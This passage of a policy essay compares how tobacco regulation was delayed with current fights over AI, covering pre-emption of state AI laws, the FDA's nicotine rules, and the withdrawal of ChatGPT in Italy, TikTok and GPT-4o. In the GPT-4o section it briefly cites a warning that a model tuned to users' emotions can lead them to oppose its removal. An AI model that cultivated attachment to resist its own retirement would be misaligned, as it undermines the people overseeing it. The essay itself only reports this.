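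In June 1964 the FTC completed a rule that would have required cigarette packs and advertisements to state that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress replaced it in 1965 with a law that required only a caution on the pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969, and barred states and cities from requiring any other health warning on packs.

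Pre-emption later also helped the companies in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the 1969 version of the warning-label law blocked smokers from suing companies for failing to put stronger warnings in advertisements after 1969, though smokers could still sue for fraud.

Smoke-free laws presented a different problem, because towns and cities passed most of the early ones. The United States has about 3,000 counties and more than 19,000 towns and cities, far too many for a company to lobby separately. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, said in 1995 that the industry "could never win at the local level", where health campaigners knew the councillors. Tina Walls of Philip Morris said in 1994 that by promoting state laws that overrode local ones, the company could "shift the battle away from the community level" to state legislatures, "where we are on stronger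 ground". These bills often included a weak statewide smoking rule, so legislators could vote for them and claim to have acted on smoking.

By the end of 1998, 30 states pre-empted local rules on smoking in public places, sales to minors or tobacco marketing, according to the CDC. At the end of 2004, 19 states stopped towns from restricting smoking in restaurants or workplaces, and 12 still did at the end of 2009. Illinois barred most of its towns from passing smoke-free rules from 1990 until 2006. Many then passed them, and statewide rules followed in January 2008, which suggests that pre-emption had been holding back rules that people wanted. Florida has pre-empted most local smoking rules since 1985, but its voters were still able to approve a statewide ban on smoking in most indoor workplaces in 2002.

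### Federal attempts to pre-empt state AI laws

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws, and the federal government has been trying for more than a year to override some of them. Most of the details below come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The information about the June draft comes from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

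| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A budget bill includes a ten-year freeze on state AI rules | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money | No court has struck down a state law as a result |
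| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A draft bill from both parties proposes a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Its sponsors introduce a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | The FTC seeks comments on a statement that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with it | Still a proposal |
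| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties for AI developers in three areas | Still in committee |

The proposals have become narrower. The FRONTIER Act covers only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and leaves states free to protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

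Her proposal would turn the federal rule from a ceiling into a floor. Suppose Congress required companies to report a serious incident within 15 days and a state required it within three. With a ceiling, companies would have 15 days everywhere, while with a floor they would have three days in that state and 15 elsewhere. A floor preserves stronger state laws but gives companies much less of the uniformity they want.

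Democrats will control the House from January 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill could also face a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. If the two sides can't agree, the states will keep their power to regulate AI by default. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning six months earlier.

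Pressure can weaken a state law even without pre-emption. Musk's company and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

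### The case for one national standard

Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's main sponsor, argues that uniform rules would give developers "clear rules of the road" and avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This argument is stronger for AI than it was for smoke-free restaurants. A restaurant in Chicago is unaffected by Peoria's smoking rules, but an AI provider usually trains one model for the whole country. If two states demand incompatible tests, the provider must satisfy both, build two versions or leave one state. Large companies can more easily afford the lawyers this requires. Some dangers also cross state lines, such as a model that helps attack power grids.

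Cigarette makers could have made a similar argument in 1965, since printing 50 different warnings on packs would have been inconvenient. The 1965 law was weak because of what Congress put in place of the rules it displaced, and the FRONTIER Act looks better on that point. A section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a new federal power to restrict an advanced model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. In 1965 Congress gave no agency a comparable power over cigarettes.

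Critics of the broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, thought it pre-empted too much state law. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written.

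States can also test laws first. If a state law fails, other states can avoid copying it, but a mistake in a federal ceiling applies everywhere until Congress corrects it, which took decades for tobacco. A pre-emption clause that expired after three years would limit that risk, though ChatGPT's growth shows how much dependence on AI could increase in that time.

### Counting the tactics in news reports

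*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how widely AI companies use tactics like these. Regulatory capture means that officials come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms that could lead to it, such as lobbying, private meetings, officials moving to industry jobs and exaggerated claims about technology, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. All but 11 articles contained at least one. Almost half also contained an argument that the researchers saw as justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

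These figures depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection their own group had assembled and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set but only 3 per cent of the second.

Labelling was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on. Some disagreement was inevitable with so many labels to choose from, but a different pair of readers might have reached a total well above or below 249.

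Birhane and colleagues' list of tactics is a useful guide to what a regulator might look for, though they do not claim that the tactics changed any law. They count the argument that "regulation stifles innovation" as a sign of capture, but an independent economist could sincerely say the same about a badly written rule.

### Snowdon's objection

In *The Corporate Playbook* (2025), Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argues that the idea of a special industry playbook is mostly a myth. He accepts that cigarette companies ran a distinctive campaign to spread doubt in the 1950s, but complains that researchers who find "tobacco tactics" in other industries never compare those industries with harmless ones or with campaigners. His institute has taken money from tobacco companies, but readers can check his argument without trusting him.

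He took six tactics from a well-known study of the tobacco industry and applied them to Action on Smoking and Health, the group that campaigned for England's 2007 smoking ban. It had used five of them:

- it lobbied politicians and quickly produced research to answer a minister's objections;
- it built a coalition of doctors, unions and local officials;
- it worked to split pubs and restaurants from the tobacco companies;
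- it used the threat of lawsuits to press employers;
- it pushed ministers to replace a partial ban with a fuller one.

The group also promoted local smoking laws to put pressure on the national government. This was the reverse of Philip Morris's state-level plan, though each side chose the level of government where it expected to win.

Snowdon adds that industries use the same tactics whether they win or lose a campaign, so the tactics alone cannot explain the results. He is right about this. His complaint about missing comparisons also applies to Birhane and colleagues, who did not count how often safety groups or unions lobbied, exaggerated or met officials privately.

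His own evidence also points to a difference in openness between the two sides. He learned about the smoking campaign's tactics from articles that its leaders published in a newspaper and a journal within about a year of winning. The public learned about Philip Morris's plans mainly because courts forced the company to hand over its papers. The research committee and the youth programmes worked only while people did not know their purpose, whereas the smoking campaign lost nothing by describing its methods.

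By that measure, much of the fight over state AI laws is ordinary politics, because the bills, their sponsors and most of their arguments are public. Companies' unpublished research on their own users is closer to the tobacco case. If a provider has found that many people cannot cut down their use of its chatbot, legislators weighing a restriction may have no way of knowing.

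## How far addiction explains the delay in regulating tobacco

Disputed science and pre-emption could delay a rule whether or not anyone was addicted to cigarettes. In August 1996, however, the FDA gave addiction as a reason not to ban them. It issued a rule that treated nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. The rule banned most vending machines, advertising near schools and sales to anyone under 18. Adults could still buy cigarettes, which by the agency's count killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.

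### The FDA's case against a ban

The tobacco companies argued that if the FDA regulated cigarettes as medical devices, it would have to ban them. The law required a "reasonable assurance" that a device was safe and effective, and the FDA had just described cigarettes as deadly. The companies therefore thought the agency's position was contradictory, and they argued that Congress could never have intended a ban.

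FDA (1996) replied that it had to compare the dangers of leaving cigarettes on the market with the dangers of removing them. About 50 million Americans smoked, and 77 to 92 per cent of them were addicted. Suddenly taking away their cigarettes "would be dangerous", the agency wrote. Many could suffer health problems, and their demand for treatment might overwhelm the health care system. Smugglers would also supply cigarettes, probably with even more tar, nicotine and toxic additives.

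The FDA treated children differently from adults because many young smokers were not yet addicted and could still stop. Few people start smoking as adults, so the FDA hoped that a rule aimed at children would reduce addiction in later generations. It argued that cigarettes were "effective" for addicted adults because they prevent withdrawal symptoms, much as methadone does for heroin users.

The FDA's prediction of a black market had the best support, with evidence from alcohol prohibition, illegal drugs and cigarette smuggling between places with different taxes. Its medical prediction was weaker, since nicotine withdrawal makes people miserable but, unlike alcohol withdrawal, rarely endangers their lives. The FDA also had a legal motive for its argument, because it needed a reason not to ban cigarettes in order to keep its authority over them. It objected to a sudden ban, and a gradual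 one might have avoided much of the harm it described.

### The Supreme Court's ruling in 2000

Cigarette makers, retailers and advertisers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the majority opinion in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). She reasoned as follows:

1. The drug law requires every product that the FDA regulates to be safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA had itself found tobacco unsafe.
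2. If cigarettes were devices, the FDA would therefore have to remove them from the market. No directions on the label could make them safe, and the agency could not give them the approval that the riskiest class of devices needs.
3. Congress had ruled out a ban. A farm law in force at the time called the marketing of tobacco "one of the greatest basic industries of the United States". Congress had also passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, and all of them assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.
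4. A product that the FDA could neither approve nor ban did not fit the drug law at all.
5. Since 1914 the FDA and its predecessor had said they had no power over tobacco sold without health claims. Congress wrote its tobacco laws knowing this, and rejected several bills that would have given the agency that power.
6. Congress would not have handed over a decision of such "economic and political significance" in so obscure a way.

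O'Connor did not dispute that a ban might harm addicted smokers, but she held that the test under the drug law is whether a product's benefits to its user outweigh its risks to that user. She wrote that to count avoiding withdrawal as a benefit, the FDA would have to treat "the very evil it seeks to combat" as good for health.

Tobacco's economic importance therefore counted for more in the majority's reasoning than smokers' addiction did. It appears in the third step, as evidence that Congress wanted the industry to survive, and in the sixth, as a reason to doubt that Congress had left the matter to an agency. In the 1965 labelling law, Congress had declared a policy of protecting commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing the public. But judges infer what Congress wanted from the words of its laws, which do not show whether a particular legislator voted on behalf of farmers,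 the companies or the smokers in his district.

The opinion does quote one official, Anthony Celebrezze, who was clearly thinking about smokers. As health secretary in 1964, he urged Congress not to put cigarettes under the drug law because that might outlaw them. He thought Americans would not accept a ban "in the light of our experience with the 18th amendment", which had prohibited alcohol.

### The dissent

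Justice Stephen Breyer disagreed in an opinion for the four dissenters, which LSU Law's *Reading a case closely* reprints. He argued that the law's wording covers cigarettes because nicotine is plainly intended to affect the body. He also argued that the law did not force the FDA to ban cigarettes, since it says the agency "may" ban a dangerous device.

Breyer used hypothetical numbers to show why the choice of remedy matters. In his example, unregulated smoking kills 4 people in every 1,000, regulated smoking kills 1, and a ban kills 2 because some smokers turn to the black market. An agency that cared about health would regulate. Under the majority's reading, it could only ban cigarettes or leave them alone, and more people would die either way.

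According to the teaching notes, the FDA has phased out dangerous drugs slowly to give patients time to change, but fear of a black market has never led it to keep one on sale. This weakens Breyer's claim that the agency was following its normal practice, though it doesn't affect his arithmetic.

He also gave a different reason for the agency's long inaction. He said the FDA had mostly denied that it had authority over tobacco because it could not prove that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects, and that the proof became available only in the early 1990s. If he was right, much of the delay came from the companies keeping their research secret.

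Addiction did contribute to the Supreme Court's decision in 2000, but indirectly. Nobody in the case wanted a ban, partly because so many people were addicted, and the majority read the existing law as requiring either a ban or no regulation. This effect did not depend on smokers lobbying. A law written for cigarettes could have allowed restrictions short of a ban, but Congress did not pass one until 2009.

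### What the 2009 act allows and forbids

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act lets the FDA set standards for tobacco products that are "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must consider the whole population, including people who might start smoking, and whether a standard would create a large demand for contraband. Congress thus required roughly the comparison that the majority had said the older law did not permit.

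The act also forbids the FDA to ban all cigarettes or require their nicotine to be cut to zero. Congress kept both decisions for itself. Concern for addicted smokers could explain these limits, but they also protected manufacturers, growers and state tax revenue. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the act, and would hardly have done so if the act had let the FDA close its main business.

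### Cutting nicotine without banning cigarettes

The limits on the FDA's authority allow it to reduce nicotine in cigarettes to a very low level. Smokers could still buy cigarettes, but the cigarettes would no longer satisfy an addiction or easily create one.

In the best-known trial of this idea, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, Eric Donny and colleagues randomly assigned 840 smokers who did not plan to quit soon to their usual brand or to free cigarettes with different amounts of nicotine. After six weeks, those given cigarettes with 15.8 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, an ordinary amount, were smoking 21.3 a day. Those given cigarettes with 0.4 milligrams per gram were smoking 14.9 a day, 30 per cent fewer, and were less dependent.

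They also showed little sign of inhaling more smoke to make up for the missing nicotine, as smokers of "light" cigarettes do, probably because the tobacco contained so little that puffing harder gave them almost no more. Participants could still buy ordinary cigarettes, and many did, so the trial can't show what would happen if every shop sold only low-nicotine ones.

A second trial, by Dorothy Hatsukami and colleagues in 2018, bears on the FDA's old fear of sudden change. It followed 1,250 smokers for 20 weeks. Those who switched at once to very low nicotine took in fewer toxic chemicals than those who reduced it in steps, but they had more withdrawal symptoms and dropped out more often. The sudden cut therefore worked better for those who stayed in the trial.

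The FDA has come close to such a rule twice. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced the plan in 2017. In October 2018 he and the health secretary called it their top priority in tobacco control, according to FDLI, an institute for food and drug lawyers. A year later the plan was no longer on the government's list of planned regulations. A spokesman told Fortune (2019) that this "does not mean the agency does not consider them a priority".

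President Biden's administration revived the plan in 2022. In January 2025, days before he left office, the FDA proposed limiting nicotine to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco in *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), about 4 per cent of the level in the trial's ordinary cigarettes. The limit would cover cigarettes, most cigars and pipe tobacco but exempt vapes and nicotine pouches, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule*. The FDA estimated that the limit would keep 48 million young people from starting to smoke by the end of the century.

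The rule then stalled again. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the Trump administration left it off its list of planned rules. The health department's agenda in the Federal Register placed it under "Completed Actions", next to a ban on menthol cigarettes that the administration had already withdrawn. But the FDA never issued a final version of either rule, so no limit on nicotine is in force.

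Opposition came mainly from manufacturers. They argued that a nicotine limit of 0.70 milligrams is effectively zero, which the 2009 act forbids, and ITG Brands said the change would take at least eight to twelve years. The companies stood to lose customers who smoke only because they are addicted, so their reliance on those customers may matter more here than the smokers' addiction itself.

Public comments fit that reading. The FDA received more than 700,000 comments on its 1995 proposal, the most it had ever received on any subject, and nearly 5,000 on the nicotine rule. Campaigns can inflate these counts with form letters, so the counts are a poor measure of opinion. Still, the nicotine rule would have changed cigarettes far more than the 1995 proposal, and it stalled without a comparable outcry. FDLI adds that the administration's tobacco decisions may partly reflect a general wish to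 shrink the government.

### Smokers who want to quit

Most smokers would like to stop. Breyer cited FDA figures that 70 per cent of smokers said they wanted to quit, 34 per cent tried each year and 2.5 per cent succeeded. The FDA's proposal in the Federal Register (1995) reported that 70 per cent of smokers aged 12 to 17 already regretted starting.

These figures make it doubtful that tens of millions of addicted smokers automatically defended the companies, and many smokers in the 1990s favoured stricter rules. But the figures don't show that smokers would have accepted prohibition, since someone who wants to quit by next year may still dread losing her cigarettes tonight.

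Smoke-free laws spread for a related reason. Under these laws, smokers can still have nicotine and only need to step outside to smoke. In 2002, 71 per cent of Florida voters approved the state's indoor smoking ban. About one in five adults in Florida smoked, so the measure could have passed even if every smoker had opposed it.

The decline in smoking gives some support to the addiction explanation. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, when Congress passed its weak labelling law, compared with about 21 per cent in 2009. Legislators in 1965 therefore risked angering twice as large a share of adults, and many may well have smoked themselves. But over the same years the scientific evidence grew stronger and lawsuits exposed the companies' files, so we can't identify a single cause from the timing.

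Politicians do seem to have worried about smokers' votes in the recent case of menthol. The FDA had proposed banning menthol cigarettes, which Black smokers are especially likely to use. The Biden administration put off the final rule during the 2024 election campaign, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025, as Rutherford reported. Addiction to nicotine can't be the whole explanation, because menthol smokers could have bought ordinary cigarettes. They might have objected to losing a flavour they liked, or to a rule that fell mostly on Black smokers, although the NAACP supported the ban.

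### Contributions, Senate rules and courts

Tobacco companies' political spending is a rival explanation for the delay. Douglas Luke and Melissa Krauss (2004) compared contributions from the companies' political committees to members of Congress from 1993 to 2000 with how those members voted on tobacco bills. Members who had received more money voted for the industry's position more often, even after the researchers accounted for party and for tobacco growing in the member's state. Companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, so this does not prove that the money changed votes. Even if it did not, it could have helped sympathetic members win re-election and keep voting the same way.

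It is also hard to tell whether industry money caused the withdrawal of the menthol rule. The Network for Public Health Law notes that a subsidiary of Reynolds American was the largest corporate donor to a political committee supporting Donald Trump in 2024, and infers that the donation influenced the withdrawal. That is possible, but its only evidence is the timing, and an administration hostile to regulation might have withdrawn the rule without the donation.

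Senate procedure also blocked legislation that had majority support. In June 1998, a bill by Senator John McCain would have given the FDA authority over tobacco and raised the price of a pack by $1.10 over five years. Fifty-seven senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill failed. The industry had spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking it, largely as a tax increase. If a simple majority had been enough, the FDA might have gained this authority a decade earlier, even with just as many addicted smokers.

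Courts have delayed tobacco regulation for reasons unconnected with addiction. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a pause on a rule that would put graphic warnings on cigarette packs without restricting smokers' access to nicotine. The judges thought the FDA had probably exceeded its power to adjust existing warnings when it created two new ones, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

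New Zealand is an example of how tobacco revenue can discourage a government from regulating. In 2022 its parliament passed a law that would have cut the nicotine in tobacco to very low levels and banned tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008. A new government repealed the law in early 2024, before those measures took effect. Its finance minister had said that the tobacco revenue kept by repealing the law would help pay for tax cuts. Addiction contributed to the repeal indirectly, because the government wanted to protect revenue that depended on addicted smokers.

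### Harmful products that did not addict anyone

If addiction were the main cause of delay, governments should have regulated harmful products that aren't addictive much faster than tobacco. The table compares cigarettes with leaded petrol, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once used in spray cans and refrigerators.

| Product | Early evidence or warnings of serious harm | First federal limit on the product | End of ordinary US sales |
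|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950 | 2009 | None |
| Leaded petrol for cars | 1925 | 1973 | 1996 |
| Asbestos | 1955 | 1973 | 2024 ban, with phase-outs |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 | 1996 |

Cigarettes had the longest delay before a first limit, at 59 years, but the delay for leaded petrol was 48 years, and drivers were not addicted to it. The length of a delay depends on its starting date, which is partly a matter of judgment. The 48 years are counted from the warnings of 1925, which followed the deaths of refinery workers. Good evidence that lead was building up in the general population came only in the 1960s, and regulators acted about eight years later. Asbestos is clearer evidence that a product can stay on the market for decades after it is linked to cancer, even if its users are not addicted.

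Whether users have a substitute might predict delay better than addiction does. CFCs fit this idea well, because they disappeared from different products at different times. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, when pumps and other propellants could already replace them. Refrigerators took longer. Some asthma inhalers kept using CFCs until the end of 2008, because patients needed a replacement that delivered the medicine equally well.

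Legislators also protected saccharin, a popular product that was not addictive. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban it after high doses caused cancer in rats. It was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and Congress postponed the ban within the year. Breyer mentioned the episode as a warning against rigid laws. Later research found that the rat result did not apply to people, so the public's resistance did no harm here.

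Asbestos is only a partial parallel, because lawsuits and alternatives had already led manufacturers to abandon it. American use had fallen by about 90% from its 1973 peak when the government tried to ban it in 1989. An appeals court threw out most of that ban in 1991, partly because officials had not properly weighed the dangers of substitutes such as asbestos-free brakes. The 2024 ban still gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to change their equipment.

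Leaded petrol is harder to fit into this comparison. Engineers knew in the early 1920s that ethanol, like lead, stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and its partners preferred lead, which worked in tiny amounts and which they could patent. In the 1970s, car makers adopted catalytic converters, which lead ruined, to meet pollution rules. New cars then needed unleaded petrol, and leaded petrol gradually disappeared as drivers scrapped their old cars.

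Who profits from the substitute seems to matter. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to sell the chemicals that would replace them and came to support an international phase-out. Cigarette companies now sell vapes and nicotine pouches, and in May 2026 the FDA moved to allow more of these products onto the market, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Smokers now have more alternatives, yet the nicotine rule has not advanced. One likely reason is that cigarettes remain very profitable.

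These are a few famous cases, not a representative sample. Addiction and the lack of good substitutes also partly overlap as explanations. Nicotine gum is a poor replacement for a cigarette because it delivers the drug slowly, which matters mainly to someone who is addicted. Dependence can delay a restriction by making the available substitutes less satisfying.

### How much of the delay addiction explains

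Addiction explains the absence of a ban better than it explains other parts of the delay. In 1964 and again in 1996, officials cited smokers' likely reaction to a ban. It was reasonable to predict a black market, and the 2009 act still prevents the FDA from imposing a ban. But the interests of growers, companies and treasuries also played a part.

Addiction is a poor direct explanation for the rest of the delay. Every smoker could still have bought cigarettes under a blunt warning in 1965, a list of ingredients or a cap on tar. Congress blocked or weakened such measures for decades, so something other than fear of depriving addicts must have caused most of this delay. The companies' money and secrecy, the farm states' votes and the Senate's rules are better explanations.

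Addiction may still have delayed regulation indirectly, by giving tobacco companies more money to fight it. Customers who cannot easily quit keep buying when the price rises, and the companies spent part of that income on lobbyists, lawyers and advertisements. It is hard to say how much this added to the delay, because the makers of leaded petrol and asbestos also held off regulators for years, and their products were not addictive.

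The tobacco record therefore supports a limited version of the worry about dependence on AI. If people come to depend on AI systems, a government will probably find it hard to take them away, especially if it acts suddenly and offers no substitute. Dependence is a much weaker reason to expect rules on testing, disclosure or design to be defeated, because users would still have a working product. If those rules are defeated, the first causes to examine are the providers' spending and the legislature's procedures.

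## What happened when digital and AI services were restricted or withdrawn

If dependence makes a product politically hard to take away, we would expect people who lost a popular digital service to have fought to get it back. The table briefly answers four questions about recent cases.

| Case | Who lost access | How they reacted | Did the restriction hold? | What else they could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
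| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Users in Italy | Complaints and a search for workarounds | Yes, for four weeks, until OpenAI met the regulator's terms | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a foreign connection |
| TikTok in the United States, 2024–2026 | About 170 million users, for less than a day | Mass calls to Congress | In part, a year late | Instagram, YouTube |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | Online protest | No, OpenAI reversed it within days for paying users | GPT-5 |
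| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Paying users who still chose it | More protest | Yes | Newer models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The Pentagon, and contractors working for it | Lawsuits by Anthropic | Yes, so far | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |

Alternatives stayed available in every case, so users faced the smaller of the two losses in the translation agency example. None of these cases shows what would happen if a government removed every AI system at once.

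### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the order was temporary and applied only to ChatGPT. OpenAI itself then withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the government, according to The Decoder (2023).

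Two weeks later the regulator published its terms (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, advertise these rights on radio and television, in newspapers and online, and ask users their age. Chan (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI met the conditions due that month. The regulator later fined the company €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, mainly on a procedural point, according to PPC Land.

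Some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. Economists could check such complaints because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records what each user does and when.

The first estimate came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. But programmers publish new versions on only about 2 per cent of days, and broader measures of output did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

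A year later, the same economists replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covers more than 36,000 users over four working days before the block and four after it, and finds no significant overall effect on output. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced ones were about 10 per cent more likely to do some productive work in the first two days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. The economists measured experience only by the age of a person's GitHub account, which is a crude measure.

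*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the four-week block and that programmers took up fewer new programming languages. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Beginners lost the most productivity, which contradicts the shorter study. That study's four days may be too short to show the effect on projects that take weeks, but a four-week period also gives other events in Italy more time to affect the results.

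Many Italians tried to get around the block. On the first working day, searches about VPNs (services that can make a user appear to be in another country) rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index of search interest. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 10 per cent that week. Searches don't measure how many people succeeded, and many employers forbid such tools.

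Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but at the time Google offered it only in the United States and Britain.

The 6.4 per cent loss was real but small, and Italy's regulator got most of what it asked for. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had had time to lose skills or reorganise their work around it. AI systems now do far more of a programmer's work, so a similar block today would probably cause a much larger loss.

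### The law against TikTok

In March 2024 Congress was considering a bill that would force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or have the app removed from app stores. On 7 March many users opened TikTok to an alert that read "Take action: Speak up against a TikTok shutdown". CBS News reported that the alert led to a page that asked for their zip code and offered a button to call their representative. Congressional offices received a large number of calls.

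The campaign failed. A House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0 that day, and the full House passed it by 352 to 65 within a week. Some members said the calls had shown why TikTok needed a new owner. In May the House Select Committee on China (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether the alerts, which had also reached children, broke the law. A similar campaign by Uber had worked in New York in 2015. But TikTok, unlike Uber, was accused of giving a foreign government a way to influence Americans, and its alert looked like an example of that influence.

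President Biden signed the TikTok bill in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. TikTok went offline for less than a day that month, then returned when President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He kept extending the delay for a year, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, for a sale already under way. Techdirt's *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025) noted in November that the app was still widely available.

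The TikTok divestiture deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together hold 45 per cent of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, more than any other shareholder. ByteDance's existing American companies also keep the advertising and shopping business, and the announcement left unclear who owns the recommendation algorithm, as Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) pointed out. Users never had to change apps. Masnick, Bode and Gellis, who thought the original fears overblown, reported in July 2026 that government lawyers had decided federal employees could have TikTok on their work devices again.

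Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture* attributes the app's survival to how embedded it is in American culture. That may be partly right. Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but in December 2024 he said he had a soft spot for it and credited it with helping him win young voters. Its users may therefore have influenced him, even though they could not sway Congress. But he was also negotiating over trade with China, and American investors wanted to buy the business. TikTok had plenty of substitutes, and in the survey of college students many users would have paid for everyone on campus to leave it, so the app's popularity alone does not explain the delay well.

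### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o without notice. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called GPT-5 cold and robotic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It permanently removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and ended developers' access the same month.

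Some users protested because they were attached to the model. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 paper on Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" over losing "a friend of my heart". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment in 27 per cent of them. Many people had other complaints. Some had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers, and one called its sudden disappearance "a huge blow to business".

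*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by theme. Posts about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company made up 15 per cent, about the same share as posts about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Another 11 per cent concerned collective action. People were evidently angry both about losing the model and about how OpenAI had removed it. These samples include only people who posted, so they can't show how the average user felt.

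It is uncertain how much users lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of the model and did not find the loss of empathy that users described. The paper also cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. In this case, users opposed the company's own decision without anyone at the company needing to organise them.

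OpenAI gave notice before it finally removed GPT-4o, and its newer models had improved. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the share among users who had a choice, because free users could no longer select the model, but it suggests that most people had stopped using it. In 1996 the FDA had worried about suddenly taking cigarettes away from addicted smokers. With GPT-4o, a six-month delay and a working substitute seem to have made removal much easier, although some users never accepted it.

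A government might have found this harder than OpenAI did. A company can ignore a small group of angry customers if the rest keep paying, but a legislator in a close race may not be able to ignore the same number of angry voters. However, OpenAI risked losing its heaviest users to a rival, and a government enforcing a rule on all providers would not face that risk.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

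In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

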